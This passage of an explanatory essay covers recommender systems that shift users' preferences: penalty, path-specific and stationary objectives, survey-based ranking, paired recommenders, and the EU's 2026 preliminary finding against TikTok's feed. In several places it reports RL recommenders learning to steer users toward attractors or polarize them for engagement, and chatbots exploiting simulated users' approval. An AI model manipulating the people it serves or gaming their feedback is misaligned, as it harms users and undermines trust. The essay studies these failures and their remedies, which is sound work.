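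In the paper's simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a user starts at 0°, and the policy moves her to 60° and shows her an item at 60°, so her engagement is 1. With her initial preferences, her engagement would have been cos 60° = 0.5, so this step adds 0.5 to the distance from her initial preferences. If random recommendations would have moved her to 20°, her engagement would have been cos 40° ≈ 0.77, so the step adds 0.23 to the distance from natural drift.

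The measure depends on which items the policy shows as well as on how far preferences shift. If the policy shows the same user an item at 30°, she likes it exactly as much with her preferences at 60° as she would have with them at 0°. That step adds nothing to the measured distance from her initial preferences, even though her preferences have moved just as far.

The penalized objective subtracts both distances from engagement:

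engagement − ν₁ × (distance from initial preferences) − ν₂ × (distance from natural drift)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of each penalty. Both distances contain engagement, so collecting terms and rescaling gives a simpler form for each step:

x_t · u_t + ν₁′(x_t · u₀) + ν₂′(x_t · u_t^random)

Here u₀ is the user's initial preferences, u_t^random is what they would have become under random recommendations, and ν₁′ and ν₂′ are the rescaled weights. A system trained this way does best by picking items that suit the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with a random feed. The researchers gave the three equal weight by setting ν₁ and ν₂ to ⅓.

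### Results in simulation

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used simulated users. The users began with tastes clustered around 130° on the circle. The simulation also had two attractors, at 80° and 270°, where users choose less randomly and a recommender can get more engagement from them. The attractor at 270° was stronger.

With random recommendations, the users stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by RL with γ = 0.99 drove them to the other attractor and concentrated them there. A myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. The table gives each policy's total engagement, measured by each of the three sets of preferences.

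| Judged by | Myopic | RL | Penalized myopic | Penalized RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalized RL earned the most engagement, but the items it led users to had no value by their initial preferences. The penalty raised the RL system's sum from 6.33 to 16.05 and cut its engagement by 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, but companies that value gains of a fraction of a percent would be unlikely to agree. The penalized system's engagement was about 8% lower than the ordinary myopic recommender's.

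The penalized RL policy was trained to maximize this same sum, so its high score shows that the training worked and that a policy could achieve decent engagement with little shift in this simulation. It doesn't show that users were better off, because the sum measures welfare only as well as the two safe paths do.

The policies in the table were trained directly on the simulated users, but a real platform would have to train on its learned model. When the researchers did this, the penalized policy still scored 15.52 on the true simulated users, and the unpenalized one scored 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly and its estimate for the penalized policy, 15.15, was nearly right, but it put the unpenalized policy's sum at 7.17, more than double the true figure. A company using such a model might pick the better of two recommenders but could still badly misjudge whether one of them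 is safe.

The simulation also made forecasting easier than it would be on a real platform. In half of the training data, the recommender showed the random feed 80% of the time, which gave the network many more examples of something close to natural drift than a real log would contain. The estimates held up when the assumed choice model was somewhat wrong, but got worse as its errors grew. Different preferences can also lead to the same choices, so a network can predict clicks well and still be wrong about what people want. And since the researchers chose a setting in which RL would benefit from shifting users' preferences, the results can't show how common such settings are in practice.

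### Random feeds as a baseline

Ideally, the natural path would be the one a person would take if she could see everything on offer and choose freely. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use random recommendations as a rough substitute, since these at least remove the recommender's influence over what she sees.

But nobody's tastes develop in a random feed. A random draw from a video library reflects what creators upload, and creators tend to upload what the old recommender rewarded. If a third of a sports app's clips promote betting, about a third of the clips in a random feed will too, and any gambling habit that results will count as natural when that feed is the baseline.

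Random content can also polarize people. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe earlier work on a model in which people's preferences move towards content they tend to like and away from content they tend to dislike. When everyone in that model sees the same randomly chosen content for long enough, the population almost always splits into two opposed camps. A penalty based on natural drift would treat this split as safe.

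*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on a real platform that cut the link between what users liked and what the platform recommended to them, while a control group kept the usual personalized feed. The change had larger absolute effects on users with more extreme tastes. Removing personalization therefore affects some people more strongly than others, which is another reason not to treat it as a neutral starting point.

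Initial preferences have a similar problem. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithmic feed after it was turned off. A company that measured "initial" preferences at that point would be protecting tastes its own recommender had helped form. Estimating what users wanted when they joined would help only if the log went back to that time.

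Ashton and Franklin object that some people welcome a shift the recommender caused. That objection would stand even if we knew exactly what life would be like without the recommender. The method penalizes the listener's new taste for jazz as heavily as the gambling habit if both are equally far from the two safe paths. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless policies, and suggest that a large departure from the safe paths should prompt a closer look. The measure is therefore more useful for reviewing a policy before launch, when people can investigate each warning, than as a penalty in automatic training, which runs without that review.

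### Removing the reward for changing users

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) aim to train a system that gets no credit for anything it achieves through its effects on a "delicate" part of the world. They call a part delicate if it is hard to write down what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their standard example is a user's preferences. Their approach avoids ranking those preferences.

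A path-specific objective counts only a recommendation's direct effect on later clicks, not the clicks it gains by changing what the user wants. It scores each recommendation by the reward that would follow if the user's preferences developed as they would have under some default action, while the recommendation's other effects stayed the same.

In the user-tampering example, polarizing a strongly left-wing user with seven right-wing articles raised the average total from 12 clicks to 18. Now suppose the objective counts clicks as if her preferences had stayed at their starting values. The seven right-wing articles still get 0.7 clicks, but the 23 left-wing ones after them get 23 × 0.4 = 9.2. The total is 9.9, which is below 12, so polarizing her no longer improves the objective.

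*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for whether a system has an incentive to control something. The system has that incentive if choosing its effect on that thing, separately from all its other effects, would change its score. Under a path-specific objective, choosing its effect on a user's preferences would not change the score, so the system has no incentive to control them.

Farquhar and colleagues use a small example to show that removing an agent's incentive to change something delicate is different from protecting it. An agent has to reach an ice cream, which is melting. The long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push the person into a river. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person in. If the objective treats the person as staying on the path whatever the agent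 does, the agent takes the long path. But if the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short one. A recommender built like this would not try to interest a user in chess, but if a friend got her hooked on it, the recommender would show her chess videos.

The researchers tested the idea on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, in which an outer loop had made readers' interests change faster. They scored the competing learners as if readers' interests had not changed, or had changed as they would if readers were shown random articles. Over 100 runs, interests changed more slowly than under ordinary scoring. Accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the change at first but led to more change in the end.

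Interests still drifted under every version. These readers grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. An accurate recommender changed them more because it kept showing the same topic.

The design is therefore safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that influence without an aim rarely does harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it. Political beliefs may be somewhat stable in this sense, which would fit the small effects in most of the feed experiments. A tendency to gamble seems much less stable, because a betting clip can prompt a vulnerable viewer to gamble regardless of why it appeared in his feed. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the content a person finds most interesting may be the content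 that would radicalize her. In that case, the direct effect alone is enough to reward the system for showing it.

Designers also have to decide which parts of a user are delicate. In the news simulation, the researchers protected readers' interests but allowed the system to build their loyalty by serving them well. On a real platform, interests and loyalty are hard to separate. Item C, which built a craving that brought users back, would be allowed if the designers classified that craving as loyalty.

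A company couldn't measure the path-specific effect with an A/B test either, because measuring it over several steps would need a user who had received the recommendations but whose preferences had developed as if she hadn't. Calculating the effect requires a simulator or further assumptions, so in practice it would depend on a model of preference change much like the one Carroll, Dragan and colleagues learn from logs.

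The objective also discourages some kinds of growth. Until her taste develops, the listener's enjoyment is 2 for jazz and 5 for pop, and a system that can't count that development will keep playing pop. She may still come to like jazz if a few tracks appeal to her immediately, but the objective doesn't reward the system for taking her through the difficult ones.

### Holding preferences still

Dean and Morgenstern go further and reward a recommender for leaving users as they were. In their model, showing an item q to a user with preferences p changes those preferences to

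new p = p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to length 1

where η sets how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, p · q is positive and she moves towards it. If she dislikes it, she moves away.

High engagement is very easy to achieve in this model. The platform can pick any item the user likes at all and show it repeatedly until her tastes match it. It needs to learn almost nothing about her. Dean and Morgenstern therefore replace engagement with the reward p_t · p₀, which is highest when her current preferences point in the same direction as her initial ones.

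They prove that always showing the item closest to her initial tastes fails unless the item matches those tastes exactly. Suppose her preferences start at 0°, the nearest items lie at 30° and −30°, and η is 1. Showing the first item once moves her preferences to about 14°, and showing it five times moves them to 29°. If the platform instead picks between the two items at random, the pulls cancel on average and her preferences move back and forth around 0°. This lowers engagement somewhat, because each item scores cos 30° ≈ 0.87 with her initial preferences, while always showing one of them would eventually score 1.

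Such a mix isn't always available. If the nearest items lay at 60° and −60°, a user who drifted past 30° towards one would begin to dislike the other, and each time she was shown the disliked item, she would move farther from it. With two items placed evenly on either side of her tastes, both must lie within 45° of them for the method to work. In general, the platform needs a library rich enough to surround each user's tastes with items she likes.

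The main proof also assumes that people become less impressionable over time, since otherwise their preferences never settle, and that the platform knows what a user wanted at the start. Dean and Morgenstern show that the platform can in principle infer these initial preferences from the user's reactions to a varied enough set of items, but they leave it to future work to develop a method that handles noisy reactions.

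A path-specific objective gives a recommender no incentive to change users, while a stationary objective gives it an incentive to keep them the same. When something other than the recommender changes a person, only the stationary objective gives the system an incentive to counteract that change.

| Event | Path-specific objective | Stationary preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting a user's tastes would raise later engagement | No reward for the shift | Lower reward if her tastes shift |
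| A friend gets her interested in chess | Rewards showing her chess | Rewards steering her back |
| A stray clip starts a betting habit | Rewards showing more betting | Rewards steering him back |

If a teacher moved the user in the example from 0° to 20°, the random mix would pull her back towards 0°. A system built to avoid manipulating people would then work against a change she had chosen for herself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues warn that penalizing every departure from initial preferences carries the same danger, which is one reason they add natural drift.

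Yet the gambler needs a design that rewards steering people back, so neither design suits both the gambler and the chess player. A platform could use different objectives for different subjects, such as by holding interest in betting steady and leaving other interests alone. It would then have to decide which subjects are dangerous, the kind of judgment both designs try to avoid.

### Looking for tests on real users

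All three designs date from 2022, and no published trial appears to have tested any of them on real users. Later studies of real users are relevant to parts of the problem.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to estimate how hard it is for people to change their preferences, a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. Among users whose preferences did change, the barrier rose significantly over the period. Outsiders can therefore look for something like lock-in without access to a company's models. But Amazon's customers and catalogue also changed enormously in that time, and ratings alone can't show how much of the rise was due to the recommender.

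Liang and Willemsen studied something close to the jazz case on Spotify. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024), they followed four randomly assigned groups of users for six weeks, starting some with a personalized playlist and others with a representative one. A study of that length can show whether a change in taste lasts beyond the first session, but researchers would also have to ask people what they had hoped for to learn whether the change was good.

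In the six-month test of alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, the team registered its index of outcomes in advance and then checked whether the new rankings lowered it, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. This method replaces each user's own standard with a public one that anyone can dispute. It suits harms that many people agree on, such as hostility between parties, better than it suits personal tastes.

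A company could test the forecasting step without applying a penalty. Before an ordinary long A/B test, it could use a model trained on its logs to predict how the new version will change what people choose. After several months, it could show both groups the same varied set of items and compare their choices with the prediction. If the model repeatedly underestimated the largest shifts, as it did in the simulation, the company would know not to rely on it to approve new recommenders.

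A trial of the penalty itself would need volunteers. The company could ask them which interests they would like to develop and which to lose, then randomly assign them to the ordinary ranking or the penalized one. Months later, it could ask whether they liked how their tastes had changed. A penalty that worked would reduce the changes people had objected to in advance and still regretted, without reducing the ones they had hoped for. Some volunteers, like the reader of harsher news, would object beforehand and approve afterwards, so the company would have to decide before seeing the results which answer to count.

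## Using what users say they want instead of viewing time

The penalty, the path-specific objective and the stationary objective all require knowing how people's preferences change or what they were at the start. A simpler option is to keep scoring each video by the user's immediate response, but to include in that response her own judgment, which she gives through a survey, a setting or a "not interested" button.

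Suppose the platform scores the prank clip, the news summary and the guitar lesson again, with one point for each expected minute and four for a like. This time it also predicts the chance that the user would call each video worth her time, and gives that prediction a weight of 2.

| Video | Score from minutes and likes | Chance of "worth my time" | Score with the survey added | Same score without minutes |
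|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| News summary | 2.9 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Guitar lesson | 2.8 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Adding the survey reverses the order, but only because its weight is large enough. With a weight of 0.5, the prank clip would still rank first.

The discount factor γ is still 0, so training doesn't reward the system for making the user want more next month. Her answers can reflect some later effects, but only as well as she foresees them. For example, if she calls a 1 a.m. prank clip a waste of time, she may be thinking of how tired she will be in the morning.

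### Surveys, controls and quality ratings

In an item survey, a platform asks users about a single post or video. Facebook and Instagram, for instance, have asked "Is this post worth your time?" Cunningham and colleagues, whose 2024 paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, point out that platforms usually choose both the users and the items at random. The surveys therefore also reach people who never like or comment. A survey can also reveal why a user liked something, which is unclear from the like alone. Someone who likes a photo of a singer at the Grammys may care about the awards, the singer or the dress.

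User controls change what the feed shows later. They include following an account, muting a word, choosing topics in the settings and pressing "not interested". People use them on their own initiative, so a small, active group supplies much of the data.

A quality rating describes the item, so it is the same for every viewer. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. These ratings reflect someone else's judgment rather than what the user says she wants, but one rating can be used for millions of viewers.

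The line between a stated preference and ordinary engagement isn't sharp. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by sixteen experts for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, treats a long comment as a clearer sign of what someone wants than a like. Facebook's experience after 2018 is a reason to doubt this, since people also commented on posts they hated. A long comment shows that a post mattered to the user, but she may still wish she hadn't seen it.

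### Predicting answers for everyone

Most users never answer a survey about most videos, so platforms train a model to predict the missing answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings. The inputs describe the video, the user and how she interacted with the video, such as how long she watched, and the target is her survey answer. The ranking score then uses the predicted answer for each candidate video in the same way as a predicted like. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using item surveys.

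One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). Predictions this weak can still help because a ranker picks from the top of a long list. Suppose half of all videos are worth a user's time, and both the predictions and the videos' true worth to her follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.2. If the system picks at random from the half with the higher predictions, about 56% of its picks will be worth her time, compared with about 70% if it picks from the top 1%.

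A weak model can therefore improve a feed overall while being wrong about many individual videos. The calculation assumes that the correlation is as strong at the very top of the list as elsewhere. The ranker makes most of its choices there, but the model has few real answers about those videos to learn from.

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model's accuracy also varied by subject, such as between cats and politics, and by user. More surveys on the subjects where accuracy is low could help.

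Platforms that rank items by predicting what users would say they want still rely on behaviour, because the predictions use engagement data. A platform can stop optimizing for viewing time and still use it to make these predictions. This matters when a regulator asks a platform to stop using viewing time.

### Effects on use, retention and quality

Usage falls substantially when platforms stop using predictions altogether. When Facebook tested a roughly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In a 2020 experiment, such feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

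The chronological feeds also showed users more bad posts. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more borderline abuse. However, the ranked feeds in these tests used quality terms as well as engagement predictions, so the results don't show that predicting engagement kept the bad posts out. The quality terms may explain much of the difference.

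When platforms add quality ratings to engagement predictions, they tend to lose some activity early and gain it back later. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and Facebook's removal of clickbait protections both fit this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that adding item surveys can raise retention above what engagement predictions achieve alone. That conclusion draws partly on the experience of people who build these systems, who know things outsiders don't. But companies are more likely to keep, and talk about, a survey term that raised retention than one that lowered it.

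The early loss makes sense if poor content engages people more. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they later say they dislike them. In an internal Facebook analysis, users were less likely than average to rate the posts with the widest reach as "good for the world" and more likely to rate them as "bad for the world". In 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher in the feed. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health content differently.

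Moehring and colleagues object to Zuckerberg's description of this pattern as natural, because creators make the posts that the ranking rewards. The pattern is also hard to measure from a log of what users saw. If a feed shows only posts that are very engaging or very good, the dull posts it shows will be good and the bad ones will be engaging. Quality and engagement will then be negatively correlated among the posts users saw, even if they are unrelated across all available posts. Workshop participants knew of this problem and still thought the conflict between quality and engagement was real, especially for politics and health.

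A ranking change can improve what users say about posts without detectably improving their lives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. Even the later six-month test of alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X found little change in these broader outcomes.

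### Few answers, flattering answers and shaped answers

Even if a platform picks survey recipients at random, the results can be skewed because some groups answer more often than others. Suppose an app has 2,000 heavy users, of whom 80% want more political clips, and 8,000 light users, of whom 30% do. Overall, 40% of users want more. If 10% of the heavy users and 1% of the light users answer, the platform gets 200 answers from heavy users and 80 from light users, and 66% of those who answer want more political clips. Weighting each group by its real size brings the estimate back to 40%. But this works only if the light users who answer resemble the ones who don't, and people who answer a survey in an app they rarely open may be unusual.

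Controls have the same problem, only worse. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use them, although the choices of those who do agree well with surveys and quality ratings. *Long-Term User Value* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute's short companion to *Better Feeds*, ranks explicit settings, where they exist, as the most robust evidence of what users want. That seems right for the people who set them, but their settings are a weaker basis for deciding what everyone else should see.

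People may also give answers that make them look good. Someone who says she wants more documentaries may skip every one, like the Netflix customer who sent back *Lawrence of Arabia* unwatched. If many people answer this way, a model trained on their answers will also recommend too many such videos to people who were never asked. A platform could check for this by asking people who requested documentaries whether they are still glad to get them a month later. It can't just check whether they watch them, because that would make viewing time the measure of what they want again.

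A feed can shape what people say they want as well as what they do. After a month of item C, the video that builds a craving, a user may sincerely say that she wants more. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests using the list of followed accounts as a sign of long-term preference when explicit settings are missing. But the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that this list partly reflects the recommender's past choices.

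This danger is smaller over a short horizon. It grows if a platform adds up survey scores over weeks, or picks new versions by how satisfied people are at the end of a long test. Item C could then win on satisfaction just as it won on viewing time. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' feedback learned to exploit a similar signal, the users' approval.

### Paired recommenders

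*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit overuse without asking users anything, by splitting the recommender into two modules. "PutIn" earns +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when she rejects it. "PutOut" earns +1 when she avoids content and −1 when she stays on for a long time.

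Each module keeps a running estimate v of how well each kind of content serves its goal, and updates it after a reward r:

new v = v + α(r − v)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose both estimates stand at 0.5 and α is 0.1. If a user accepts a video and slides into a long session, PutIn's estimate for that content rises to 0.55 and PutOut's falls to 0.35. In the basic design each module learns from its own interactions. In the "paired-trained" version, every interaction updates both.

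Each simulated user has a habitual system and one that plans ahead, much like the two-selves model, and a parameter sets the weight of each system. A short visit has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, and long use has bad after-effects. The researchers ran 200 simulations, each 100,000 steps long, for each type of user.

When both modules sought engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly ended up in addictive patterns, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left. The basic PutIn–PutOut design reduced addiction, but over time many users quit altogether. Slowing PutIn's learning helped because PutOut could then keep up. Paired training produced the most stable balance between using the app and doing other things, and Livella and colleagues report that it did not sacrifice engagement. Paired training also worked with 16 kinds of content instead of four.

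The researchers designed these users to suffer from long sessions, and PutOut's reward penalized long sessions. The simulation shows that opposed goals don't have to cancel out or drive everyone away. It can't show whether long sessions harm real people, or which ones do. PutOut would treat two hours of guitar practice like two hours of prank clips, so someone at the company would have to decide how long is too long for each kind of content.

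### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this "rabbit hole effect" harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

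A toy calculation shows how quickly such a loop could run. Suppose a tenth of the videos in a girl's feed are about weight loss, she watches each of them for twice as long as other videos, and their share of each new feed equals their share of her viewing time in the last one. Their share of the feed then rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78% in five rounds, even though her tastes haven't changed. If pressing "not interested" halves the ratio of weight-loss videos to others once, it sets the loop back by only one round.

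A fully myopic system can produce this loop by treating each long viewing time as a request for more, even if it isn't rewarded for changing anyone. The alleged harm is thus mainly a case of ignoring later effects, although a system with a longer horizon could also learn to exploit the loop.

Commission officials told reporters they had chosen to study videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), they analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the tests.

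The published evidence for the loop is stronger than the evidence for harm. Moehring and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers opened accounts as minors, engaged steadily with harmful content, and were then shown substantially more of it. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. Test accounts show how the feed responds to steady interest, but not how often real teenagers behave that way or what happens to their mood.

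The Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommender leads people into rabbit holes, and that its measures against them did not work. Those measures include "dispersion", which is meant to break up runs of similar videos. In the Commission's view, the measures don't reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "not interested" stops working after a while because viewing time takes priority over the user's choice.

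TikTok's 2025 risk report gives some support to the charge that the company assessed its risks poorly. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that TikTok acknowledged the risk of repeated exposure but did not state how much repetition it tolerates. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so those removals don't show whether it works. TikTok also measured its user tools by how many people adopted them instead of by their effect.

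The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and to disable viewing time as an indicator for recommending content, according to two accounts of its press release IP/26/2361 (The Brussels Times, *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*, 2026; Bot Mutiny, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026). *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) describes the request more loosely, as more weight on explicit preferences and an end to reliance on viewing time. The wording in the press release means the Commission is asking TikTok to stop using viewing time, not just to give it less weight. The Commission also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm. These are its views "at this stage of the investigation", and not yet an order.

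If the wording bars TikTok from using viewing time as an indicator of any kind, TikTok presumably couldn't use it to predict survey answers either, and would know very little about people who never press a button. Likes are not on the list of signals to disable, even though the Commission's account of the loop includes them. A feed that replaced viewing time with likes could create the same loop, though more slowly for people who seldom like anything.

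TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. It can examine the evidence and reply in writing, but had not yet done so as of 16 November, according to Dittmer. If the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* that the Commission would rather see the problems fixed than impose a fine, and that the case has no fixed deadline.

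The finding is the third against TikTok in 2026. In February the European Commission objected to addictive design and asked for limits on infinite scroll and for screen-time breaks, including at night. A July finding concerned the protection of minors' accounts. Related proceedings against Instagram and Facebook continue. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

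### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

The European case concerns changes to one company's signals, while Moehring and colleagues propose rules for every platform. They warn against treating chronological feeds as the only alternative to engagement ranking. Four of them also wrote the workshop paper with Cunningham, so the two documents are not independent evidence.

Under their main proposals, platforms would publish the data and weights their recommenders use, their measures of long-term user value, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that build the recommenders. Users could choose between recommenders, including at least one optimized for long-term value. Minors would get that kind by default, or a non-personalized one if the platform knew too little about what benefits them over time. Platforms would also continuously run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months, publish the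 combined results and let independent auditors check them.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute defines "long-term value" in terms of people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences and lets each platform choose how to serve them. It rules out inferring those preferences from ambiguous behaviour alone, so a company couldn't cite high retention as sufficient evidence that it was serving them. As an outside check, it suggests surveying people about whether they regret their time on the platform or feel they have lost control of it. A question about regret would detect the guitar learner's sleepless nights but miss the man converted to conspiracy videos, because he doesn't regret watching them.

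### Which failure each demand addresses

A demand can help with ignoring later effects, with exploiting them, or with only one of the two.

| Demand | Proposed by | Ignoring later effects | Exploiting later effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely more on explicit preferences | Commission | Reduces it where users foresee the effect | Reduces it for changes users resent |
| Stop using viewing time | Commission | Slows the repetition loop | Removes one reward for it |
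| Easier controls | Commission | Lets users correct effects they notice | Lets users correct effects they notice |
| Regular tests of the algorithm | Commission | Detects it if the tests are long | Depends on what the tests measure |
| Published weights and team metrics | Knight-Georgetown group | Shows whether later effects count at all | Shows which later behaviour earns rewards |
| Long-term value as the default for minors | Knight-Georgetown group | Reduces it if the measure is sound | Reduces it if the measure is not retention |
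| Holdouts of 12 months or more | Knight-Georgetown group | Detects it | Detects it only with measures beyond engagement |

Publishing the weights does not by itself reduce either failure. Outsiders could see that a formula counts only immediate responses, or that it rewards return visits, but not how either affects users. They may learn more from the metrics used to evaluate teams. If a company promotes engineers for raising daily use over six months, it has an outer loop that selects for lasting changes in users, even if the ranking formula looks harmless.

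A year-long holdout is the best way to detect ignored effects, but it can mislead auditors about exploitation, because item C would have the most total minutes. To detect exploitation, the auditors would need to measure users' regret, their willingness to give up the app, or their behaviour after both groups had returned to the same feed.

Holdouts also put users at risk when the change being tested is a safety feature. Martin recounts that, according to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him. A rule requiring year-long holdouts would need to exempt safety features or require a holdout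 to end once harm appears. Either provision would leave less evidence about whether those features work.
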